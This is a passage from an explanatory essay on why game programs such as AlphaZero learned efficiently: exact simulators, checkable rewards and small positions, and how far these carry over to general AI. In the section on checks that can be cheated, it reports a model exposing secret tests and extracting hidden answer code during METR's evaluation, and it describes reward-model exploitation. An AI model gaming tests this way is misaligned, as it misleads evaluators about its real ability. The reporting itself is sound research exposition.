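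In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero. When it searched with its learned model for 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training, it still played as well as a program that searched with the true rules. On 57 Atari video games, however, more search helped only a little, and the benefit stopped at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

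A learned model can also require a lot of practice. On Atari, MuZero used 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A second version reused old experience more thoroughly and needed 200 million frames, or about 39 days, but its median score across the games was 731% of the human level, compared with 2,041% for the full version. An emulator can produce ten years of Atari play in hours, but a robot in a warehouse can't practise that fast.

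MuZero's model is also less complete than its results suggest. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model predicts poorly for styles of play unlike those it was trained on. MuZero still plays well because its policy, p, directs the search towards moves for which the model is more accurate.

A model can therefore be wrong in detail and still be good enough for planning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a formal version of this idea called value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment if it gives the right values for a chosen set of strategies and value functions (ways of scoring situations), even if it gets other things wrong. As the set grows, fewer models qualify, and in the limit only the true one does. This suggests that a narrow program can plan with a small, partly wrong model, while a general system needs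 a more accurate one because it must handle many more goals and strategies.

### When errors accumulate

If a simulator gets each step right with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all of 200 steps right, about the length of a game of Go, is 0.99^200, or about 13%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and notes that at this rate the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps.

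For quantities such as the position of a robot's arm, the size of the error matters as well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the total error. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by up to L, the total after H steps can reach roughly ε × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1). With L = 1.1, the total can exceed 1,000ε after 50 steps, while with L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10ε. A marble in a bowl is an example of the second case, since it ends up at the bottom even if the simulator gets its starting position slightly wrong.

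Planning makes a simulator's errors more harmful, because a planner looks for the actions with the best predicted results and so tends to choose those whose results the simulator overestimates. The textbook calls this model exploitation. If a faulty chess simulator let a rook jump over a pawn in one position out of 10,000, a strong search would steer towards those positions, and a program trained on the resulting games would learn to aim for them.

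The 13% figure is often too pessimistic, because some errors don't matter. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate text-based environments by predicting the text returned after each action. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, a model with 7 billion parameters reproduced the exact text only 71% of the time. If every mismatch ruined a simulation, only about 3% of ten-step simulations would be usable. Yet when agents chose their actions inside the simulator and the researchers replayed those actions in the real game, the agents succeeded 92% as often as when they played the real game. Many of the mismatches were probably only differences in wording.

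Real data can also stop a simulator's errors from accumulating. The same kind of simulator did worse on WebShop, an imitation shopping site, where the corresponding figure averaged 67%. It had to generate search results, and the products in them often differed from the real ones. When each run started from real search results, the figure for the language model GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

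Repeating a step can remove errors if they are independent. If each try is right 99% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 99.97% of the time, and a 200-step line is then entirely correct about 94% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this approach to a disk-moving puzzle, giving each step to separate calls of a language model. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew. But few real tasks are like this puzzle, where each step has a single correct answer that depends only on the current state.

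Results can be worse than the formula implies when one error makes others more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters later corrected only about 19% of its mistaken steps. An agent at least gets error messages that could alert it to a mistake, while a simulator that runs without real-world feedback has nothing to check its predictions against.

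### Which tasks have a simulator

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) sorts tasks by the time and resources each action takes. She reports that language-model agents that learn by trial and reward have become superhuman in games, mathematics and coding, where a trial takes little of either. They have not done so in robotics, machine-learning engineering or scientific experiments, where each trial wears down a machine, takes hours or uses up laboratory materials. The table extends her classification to other kinds of work.

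| Task | Available simulator | How exact and how cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program that checks each step | Exact and cheap |
| Code | The computer that runs it | Nearly exact and usually cheap, though real users and other systems behave in ways a test can't reproduce |
| Computer use | Copies of websites and applications, or a language model that imitates them | Exact for what developers copied, approximate for the rest |
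| Robotics and laboratory work | Physics software, or a network trained to predict what happens next | Approximate, and best for short tasks |
| Persuasion and customer service | Language models that play the other person | Cheap but unlike real people in important ways |
| Projects lasting months | None beyond simulators for some of their parts | A full trial takes as long as the project |

The bottom row is the furthest from Go. If a system had to attempt a three-month project as many times as AlphaZero played Go, the attempts would add up to more than five million years of work. General systems need far fewer trials than that, but nobody can speed up a project that consists mostly of waiting for other people, deliveries or experiments.

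### Simulators for software agents

Most work on computers is harder to simulate than code, which a machine can run, but easier to simulate than persuasion. Developers can copy an online shop or an office application and let agents practise in the copy, but they have to build and maintain each copy. A learned simulator, often called a world model, could replace many of them.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained two language models to imitate seven kinds of computer environment, including command lines, Android phones, web pages and search engines. The training data included more than 10 million records of agents interacting with real environments. The larger model has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token.

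The team then compared the predictions with what the real environments had returned. On a scale of 0 to 100, the larger model averaged 58.7, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The best score for software engineering was 68.5, but the best for search was only 37.8, because the simulator has to predict what is on the live web.

Training in these imperfect simulators helped agents in real environments, though not always. An agent that practised on 4,000 simulated office and coding tasks improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general language model as the simulator, the gain was 1.3 points on the first test and zero on the second, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

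In another experiment, agents had to use outside tools such as databases and code repositories. Plain simulation lowered the success rate on one test from 32.4% to 31.5%. The rate rose to 36.1% only when the simulator also received a detailed description of the hidden state, such as what the database contained and which requests should fail. The team derived these descriptions from successful runs in real environments, so it still needed the real environments to build the simulated ones.

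The search experiment is stronger evidence that a simulator needn't be exact, because consistency mattered more than truth for teaching an agent to search. For each of 1,000 fictional worlds, a simulator generated search results and web pages consistent with a database of invented facts. An agent that practised only in these worlds raised its score on a real search test from 34.0 to 50.3, while one that practised on a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same early stretch of training. The invented facts prevented the agent from answering from memory, and the simulated search results left out full answers, so it learned to open the pages.

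These simulators need far more computation than the rules of Go. If the larger Qwen model writes 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) to predict one response, it performs roughly 3 × 10^13 FLOP, whereas updating a Go board takes at most a few thousand operations. At that rate, AlphaZero's three trillion imagined moves would take about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. No developer would train an agent with that many steps, but the comparison shows how little of AlphaZero's method carries over unchanged. The Qwen team writes that its purpose is to get a wider range of environments, and more control over them, than real systems allow, not to reduce costs.

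Li and colleagues found that the amount of training data and the model size a learned simulator needs depend on how open-ended the environment is. Models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 recorded runs, were enough to capture most of the behaviour of rule-governed worlds. Simulating a shopping site took about 70,000 runs and benefited from larger models. Simulators of a collection of software tools were still improving at 160,000 runs.

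### Robots and people

Robotics has long had physics simulators, and skills learned in them can transfer to real machines, though not always reliably. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a robot trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones succeeded in only 35% of its real attempts on average, though it outperformed comparison systems trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that practice in simulation raised a model's success on simulated tasks from 1.6% to 74.4%, and that the skills also transferred to a new robot and to the real world.

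Learned world models often do better than physics software. *World-Gymnast* (2026) found that robots trained in a world model succeeded more often on three of four real tasks than robots trained in a conventional simulator. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), practice guided by a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *WorldSample* (2026) combined a world model with practice on the real robot, raising average success over five tasks from 56% to 82%. On two of those tasks, the robot needed a third to a half fewer real steps.

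The accuracy of the model still limits the gains. In *WoVR* (2026), a simple method of practising in a learned model added 13.4 points to the success rate of one robot arm, but only 3.4 points on a noisier one. All of these experiments also use short tasks, such as lifting a bottle or closing a laptop, and some include very few attempts. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports that practice in world models raised progress on a bottle-lifting task from 10% to between 25% and 30%, with only ten attempts per system.

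People are harder to simulate than objects. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks in which a user asks an agent for help. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and were rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing work and found a large gap in behavior. Neither paper tested persuasion, but an agent trained to persuade such agreeable simulated users would probably learn tactics that fail on people who push back.

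### What text supplies without a simulator

The obvious objection is that language models acquired broad ability from text, without practising in a simulator. Text contains much of what a simulator would teach, because people write down what happened when they ran a program, mixed two chemicals or asked for a refund. A network that learns to predict such text also learns something about what these actions lead to.

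Li and colleagues' experiments give a rough measure of how well a model trained on text can simulate an environment. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the exact response of a simulated household 65% of the time without any examples and 77% with three. A much smaller model reached nearly 100% after training on records of that household. On the shopping site, three examples didn't help Claude, which stayed below 60%. Training on text therefore gives a model a partial simulator of many things, which direct experience can improve.

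Training on text also reduces the practice an agent needs. The Qwen search agent made its gains within about 60 updates, while AlphaZero, which started from random play, made 700,000. An update isn't the same amount of work in the two cases, but the gap is so large that AlphaZero's 21 million games are a poor guide to how much practice a text-trained system needs.

This objection refutes the claim that general ability is impossible without a good simulator, but it is a weaker defence of the analogy with games. KataGo's 50-fold saving came largely from making better use of practice games that it could generate with compute alone, and a system that learns mainly from text must find its savings elsewhere. Self-play can also produce as many games as the hardware allows, while the supply of human-written text is limited. Yang's examples of superhuman performance all come from fields where practice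 takes few resources, so simulators may matter more for surpassing human experts than for matching them.

### Whether a finished system can shrink without a simulator

The lack of a simulator may also matter much less once a system has been trained. Its developer runs the slow, expensive trials once and can then distil the result into a small network. If this works, the missing simulator makes training more expensive but doesn't determine how much hardware the finished system needs. MuZero offers some support for this. It played Atari games well even with a single simulation per move, which means without looking ahead, because its network had learned much of what the search had found during training.

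Distillation needs inputs that cover the situations the small system will face. In chess, a program can easily generate as many as it needs from the rules. A company that answers questions for many users has a similar supply, because they keep sending it new ones. Tasks with many steps are more difficult, because each situation depends on what the system did earlier. A small system makes mistakes that the large one wouldn't, and these lead to situations that the large system's records don't contain.

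The nearest test comes from Li and colleagues, who trained simulators rather than agents. One simulator for science tasks learned only from the runs of a strong model, GPT-4o. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini planned inside it, its plans worked in the real environment only 49% as often as when it acted there directly. Training on the same number of runs, drawn from four different models, raised that ratio to 81%. For models already represented in the mixture, the average hardly changed.

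Developers could correct a small agent by letting it act, collecting the situations it gets into, and having the large system show what it should have done. This requires an environment for the agent to act in, but the simulator can be less exact than the one AlphaZero needed. If a simulator wrongly awards a win during self-play, the network learns something false about the game. If it produces an odd situation during distillation, the large system can still respond sensibly, so the small network learns a correct response to a situation that may never arise. In Li and colleagues' science tasks, an agent trained on 1,000 successful runs in a learned simulator did about as well as one trained on 1,000 real runs.

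The reply therefore holds well for short tasks with plentiful records, and for tasks where a learned simulator is roughly right. It is weaker for rare emergencies and projects that take months, because the records are few and the simulators are poor. In those cases, a small system might match the large one on ordinary days but fail when something unusual happens, and a developer without a simulator would have trouble finding this out in advance.

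## Rewards that can be checked automatically

A simulator shows a learner what its actions lead to, but the learner also needs to know whether the outcome was good. In a board game, the rules determine both. A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program can compute reliably, such as a win, a passed test or a checked proof. Chess and Go have always had verifiable rewards. Developers of general AI lacked them for most tasks but have recently found them for a growing share, so general AI may be becoming more like the games in this respect.

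### What the result of a game conveys

A program can work out exactly who won a game of Go with very little arithmetic. A player can earn the reward only by reaching a position that the rules count as won, so it can't fake a win. Winning is also the goal itself, so a program that earns more reward is a better player. In most other work, the reward only stands in for the goal, as an exam mark stands in for knowing medicine.

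As KataGo's training showed, though, a single result carries little information. If a player wins with probability p, and draws are impossible, the result conveys on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Self-play keeps the figure close to its maximum, because the opponent is always about as strong as the player. Even so, the results of AlphaZero's 21 million practice games of Go came to at most 21 million bits, or 2.6 megabytes.

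Most of the training signal came from the search before each move. In the earlier worked example, the loss term that compares the network's probabilities with the search's was 0.99, and its minimum possible value was 0.80. The difference of 0.19, or about 0.27 bits, is how much the search corrected the network's probabilities. If the correction were that large on every move of a 200-move game, the search would supply about 50 bits per game, while the game's result would supply only one bit.

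Everything the search finds out about Go is already implied by the rules. The search uses computation to apply those rules and correct the network at every move. The results of games still matter, because the search relies on the network's forecasts of who will win, and only finished games show whether those forecasts are right.

### DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) applied it to a language model, using rewards that simple rules could compute. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained only to predict text. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They gave it problems with known answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic. In mathematics, a checking program compared the model's final answer with the reference answer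 and awarded 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against a set of test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its answer in the required format.

At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. The training method then compared the attempts at the same problem with each other:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

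Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to write answers like the four correct ones and less likely to write answers like the others. Further terms limit how much one update can change the model. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem.

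After 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers became much longer, although the reward did not favour length, and it went back over its own work more often. The run took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, which would cost about $202,000 at rental prices, excluding the base model's training.

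Those steps contain 5.3 million attempts. At one bit each, the model received less than 0.7 megabytes of information about which answers were right. That is too little to account for the mathematical ability it then showed, so most of that ability must have been in the base model already. Guo and colleagues hold a similar view. Unlike AlphaZero, which started without pretraining, the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

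The speed of the check also mattered. Testing a fix to a real software project takes much longer than checking a number, so the DeepSeek team did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1, was rated 2029 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, against 1134 for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. On a test of repairs to real projects, the score rose only from 42.0% for V3 to 49.2% for R1.

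A checker is useful for distillation too. The team had an intermediate model answer each problem several times and kept only the correct solutions. This produced about 600,000 worked examples, which the team also used to train several much smaller models.

### Proof checkers in the role of the rules

The DeepSeek team left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a written argument is valid. Lean, a formal language for mathematics, removes this difficulty because its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Google DeepMind (2024) combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm to build AlphaProof, which trains itself to prove statements in Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in full. Lean does for AlphaProof what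 the rules of Go did for AlphaZero, because it determines which steps are legal and when a proof is complete. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

Mathematics has no opponent to supply problems of the right difficulty, so AlphaProof needed another source. According to Nature Asia, it trained on 80 million statements that a program had translated into Lean. Translation mistakes do little harm in training, since a mistranslated statement is still a valid problem to practice on. They matter much more when someone wants to settle a particular problem, because the compiler guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

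In May 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, in which several language-model agents search for proofs with feedback from the Lean compiler. The fuller version, which can also call on AlphaProof, solved 9 of the 353 problems it attempted from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for 56 years. The Decoder reports a cost of a few hundred dollars and says the agents were good at spotting flawed translations in the existing literature. Because the compiler had confirmed the finished parts of each proof attempt, mathematicians could focus on the gaps.

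A success rate of 2.5% would be nearly useless without a checker, since somebody would have to read hundreds of wrong proofs to find the nine right ones. A checker rejects the wrong ones automatically, using only computation. If a system has a 1% chance of proving a statement on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one proof, and the compiler identifies it. A checker therefore helps after training as well, because a weak system can compensate by making more attempts, which saves memory but not arithmetic.

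Even in mathematics, much of the work has no automatic checker. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* distinguishes formal systems like this one from informal ones, which write ordinary mathematical prose that human experts have to check. A compiler also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving.

### The case that general AI is acquiring this property

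In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but seconds to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years.

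Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable. The table applies them to Go and to four kinds of general work.

| Property | Go | Formal proof | Code with tests | Factual essay | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Yes | Yes, as to validity | Mostly | Partly | Broadly |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Often | Seconds to hours | Hours | Years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with many readers | Only with many volunteers |
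| The check matches real quality | Exactly | Exactly, for the formal statement | Only as far as the tests go | Roughly | Roughly |
| Answers have a graded score | Yes, the margin in points | No, but parts can be confirmed | Yes, the share of tests passed | Yes, but readers differ | Yes |

People can move a task towards the left of this table by preparing the check in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. The DeepSeek team prepared tests for 7,655 programming competition problems whose official tests were not public. A language model wrote programs that generated test inputs. The team used solutions known to be correct to throw out faulty tests, and kept the tests that exposed solutions known to be wrong.

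Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks struggle to become popular, so the record contains few of the tasks that would test his claim. An easy check also isn't enough to make a task easy to solve. Programs could always check who had won a game of Go, but it took decades before one could beat a professional. Cryptography is a more extreme case, since anyone can quickly test a guessed key but nobody can search through all the possible keys. Wei excludes such cases by limiting his prediction to solvable tasks, which makes it safer but less informative. His claim is more convincing when applied to training, because a learner improves fastest when it gets many reliable corrections per hour, and tasks with quick, exact checks provide them.

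In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predict that a new generation of agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they place AlphaGo in an era of simulation and say that GPT-3 began an era of human data. They date the era of experience from 2024, when AlphaProof learned by continual interaction with a formal proving system. If Silver and Sutton are right, general AI is returning to the way game programs learned, with the breadth of language models added.

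AlphaProof is good evidence that the two approaches can be combined, but weaker evidence that the combination will work outside mathematics, because Lean is as exact as the rules of Go and a computer can run it as often as necessary. An agent that learns from experience in a hospital or a company would have to wait for its results, and often could not tell which of its actions had caused them.

### How little a pass or fail teaches

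In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates how much less a model learns per token when it must wait longer for a result. He compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In pre-training, each token provides at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model has learned to predict most of the text. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learns only whether its answer was right receives at most one bit for all of them. Ord guesses that a model writes around a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour or two, so each token carries about a millionth of a bit. He also quotes the software developer Steve Newman on month-long projects, which would yield one bit of learning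 per month.

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel separates two causes of the shortage by treating bits per FLOP as samples per FLOP times bits per sample. Long tasks reduce samples per FLOP, and tasks that a model nearly always fails or passes reduce bits per sample. At a success rate of 1%, an attempt yields 0.08 bits on average, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt needs about 125,000 tokens to gain one bit.

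On this measure, the result of a game of Go is no better. With 200 moves and 800 simulations per move, AlphaZero ran its network about 160,000 times per game to obtain one bit about who had won. A reasoning model that answers a mathematics problem in 10,000 tokens gets one bit from a sixteenth as many runs, though of a much larger network. AlphaZero made up for this because its search supplied about 50 more bits per game, or one per 3,000 runs. Go was therefore so efficient to learn because it combined a checkable result with a search that could turn that result into feedback on every move. DeepSeek's method has no equivalent of that search, but AlphaProof does, because Lean checks every step.

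Ord points out several weaknesses in his own argument. The one-bit limit applies only to pass-or-fail tasks, and partial credit could raise it. Some bits are also more useful than others, since knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is not. The DeepSeek run supports this second objection, because less than a megabyte of success signals multiplied the model's AIME score by five.

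A second argument is that scaling up reinforcement learning improves a model less than scaling up its thinking time by the same factor. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the slopes of OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3. Letting a model think 100 times longer typically raised its score on AIME, a mathematics exam, from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised scores about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

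Developers could accept this rate while reinforcement learning used only a tiny part of the training compute. Once it uses as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total compute from 2 units to 11, or 5.5-fold, and later increases raise the total by close to tenfold. A chart from the company xAI suggests that reinforcement learning caught up with pre-training in July 2025, with its Grok 4 model.

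Game programs came to need less computation to run partly because extra training replaced search during play. Ord cites a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a later study by Villalobos and Atkinson, which both estimate that 100 times more training is equivalent to about 1,000 times more computation at the time of use. At that rate, a tenfold increase in training cuts the computation needed to run the system roughly 30-fold, compared with threefold in Ord's figures for reinforcement learning in language models. If both estimates are right, extra training reduces the computation needed to run a reasoning model much less than it did for a game program.

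*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, disputes the size of the gap. Epoch accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making longer reasoning useful. But it considers the data thin, because Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts whose details OpenAI did not publish. In a comparison at much smaller scale, another training method had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's, and the methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. Reasoning can also become shorter. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The exact figure of 10,000 may well be out of date, but nothing in Epoch's reply suggests that models now learn efficiently from long tasks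 judged only once, at the end.

### Checks that a system can cheat

An automatic check has to reject every wrong answer a system might find, including ones the check's designers never thought of. Training makes this harder because it reinforces any behavior that earns the reward, and a trick that passes the check gets the same reward as a real solution.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to measure its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

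| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also thinks that how often a model cheats can depend partly on the wording of the tasks and prompts.

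METR was measuring the model, not training it, but developers face the same choice when they set a training reward. A developer who doesn't notice the cheating is in effect using the last row of the table as the reward, and the model learns to cheat better. Elo ratings don't have this problem, because a chess program can affect only the board. A software agent, however, works on a computer that may also contain the tests, the answers or the scoring program.

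Better checks can close particular loopholes. The proof checker Lean closes most of them for proofs, and a developer can move the tests to a machine the agent can't reach. But an agent with more freedom has more possible loopholes, and useful office work requires a good deal of freedom.

### Rewards from a judge

If no program can check a task, a developer can have a second model judge the answers. For writing, advice and open questions, the DeepSeek team trained a reward model, a network that scores each answer for helpfulness. The team trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared four times each. It trained another reward model on 106,000 labelled examples to judge whether answers were safe.

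These scores were easy to exploit. In one run, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. The team therefore used judged rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, and used none for reasoning tasks. The team also warns that large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable check remains unsolved.

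The judged rewards seemed to work when used that briefly. The final stage raised the model's score from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended answers. But the judge in both tests was another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, so part of the gain may be skill at getting high scores from such judges. Better evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 shared first place there in a ranking that corrects for answer style.

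A judge can also grade answers using a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. The rubric replaces one vague question with several narrower ones, and some of these, such as whether a letter mentions the deadline, are nearly as easy to check as arithmetic. But a rubric can reward only what its author thought to include, and a model can learn to mention every point without addressing any of them well.

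### Whether checked skills carry over

General AI systems would need far fewer automatic checkers if training on checkable tasks also made them better at everything else. DeepSeek's intermediate models allow a rough test of this, because between the versions called Dev1 and Dev2 the team used reinforcement learning on checkable problems, without judged rewards.

| Test | Dev1 | Dev2 |
|---|---|---|
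| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, hard questions in many subjects | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| Aider, code editing in several languages | 6.7 | 25.6 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions about format | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended answers | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended answers | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Reasoning improved greatly, including in subjects beyond mathematics, although the training had included science questions. Instruction following and open-ended answers improved little or not at all. The rise in the SimpleQA score is surprising, because mathematics and logic problems teach few obscure facts. Dev1 had scored lower on that test than the model before it, so the training probably restored access to knowledge already in the network.

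This is one experiment on one model, but the pattern is consistent with a hypothesis in Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He thinks reinforcement learning makes systems very good at the tasks they practise and helps less with other tasks. DeepMind had hoped that learning one Atari game would help its program learn others, but it usually interfered. When developers enlarged pre-training, however, models improved at thousands of tasks nobody had planned for, because the training text covered them. DeepSeek's results are a little more hopeful than DeepMind's, since skills did transfer between kinds of reasoning.

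### Which abilities have a checker

Formal proofs, calculations with a definite answer, programming puzzles and problems with a measurable target, such as packing shapes into the smallest space, can be checked automatically almost as fully as games can. For these, a developer can expect practice to be limited mainly by compute, and can train a small system on the answers from a large one that pass the check. The hardware needed to train systems for such work may shrink as it did for game programs, though reasoning models still get much of their skill from computation done each time they run.

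Software engineering, web research and office tasks can be checked automatically only in part. A test can show that a program runs correctly today, but not that other people will be able to maintain it in five years. It may be easy to confirm a search agent's answer but hard to check its judgement about which sources to trust. Developers can keep improving these checks, but they have to stay ahead of systems that are also getting better at finding the gaps.

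Long projects judged only at the end, scientific hypotheses that take years to test, and work whose quality is a matter of taste or trust mostly can't be checked automatically. Systems learn these tasks from human examples, judges' ratings, and skills that carry over from checkable work. A single job often includes tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not. A lawyer's citations are easy to look up, the soundness of an argument is harder to assess, and whether the client should have settled may never become clear. Wei expects AI to develop a "jagged edge", with much greater ability at verifiable tasks. The hardware needed for a fixed level of ability would then also fall unevenly, and small machines would be able to check citations well before they could exercise legal judgement.

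## Small positions, single skills, and games that lack them

Exact simulators and checkable rewards make a skill easier to learn, but the work a finished program does for each decision depends on other things, above all how much information it has to take in. Chess and Go programs take in very little, and each has only one skill to store.

### How many bits a decision depends on

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so recording a position takes 361 × log₂ 3, or about 572 bits. That is 72 bytes, roughly a line of text. It matches the figure of about 10^172 possible positions in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Chess has about 10^45 legal positions, so about 150 bits are enough to identify one.

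Those few bits are also nearly all a player needs, since it hardly matters how the position arose. A legal file or a code base has no comparably short summary that would be enough to work from. At Ord's figures of 3 to 16 bits per token, a code base of a million tokens contains between 3 million and 16 million bits, equivalent to 5,000 to 28,000 Go positions.

A language model has to keep what it has read in working memory. For every token, each layer of the network stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To write the next token, the model compares the current one with all the stored keys and blends the values that match best. The memory this takes is

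tokens × layers × 2 lists × numbers per list × bytes per number

A typical model with 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers and lists of 1,024 numbers at two bytes each. It would store about 330 kilobytes for each token. A 10,000-token conversation would fill 3.3 gigabytes, and the million-token code base would fill 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes the parameters take up.

The amount of computation also grows. A typical Go network performs about 2 billion operations to judge a position, so a move with 800 lines of search takes about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP. A language model with 17 billion active parameters uses around 3 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so reading the code base once takes about as much computation as 20,000 Go moves, not counting the comparisons between tokens.

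Like the running total that NNUE keeps for a chess position, the stored keys and values save the program from starting afresh at every step. The NNUE total stays the same size however long the game lasts, but the model's store grows with every token. Developers can shrink the store by rounding its numbers, sharing them between parts of the network, or restricting most layers to recent tokens.

One objection to the whole comparison is that a single decision may depend on only a few facts. A programmer can fix a bug without holding the entire code base in mind, and so can an agent that can search files. But the relevant facts in Go are already on the board, while an agent working on a code base has to find them first, and a small system that looks in the wrong file will miss them without detecting the error.

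### Hex on boards of different sizes

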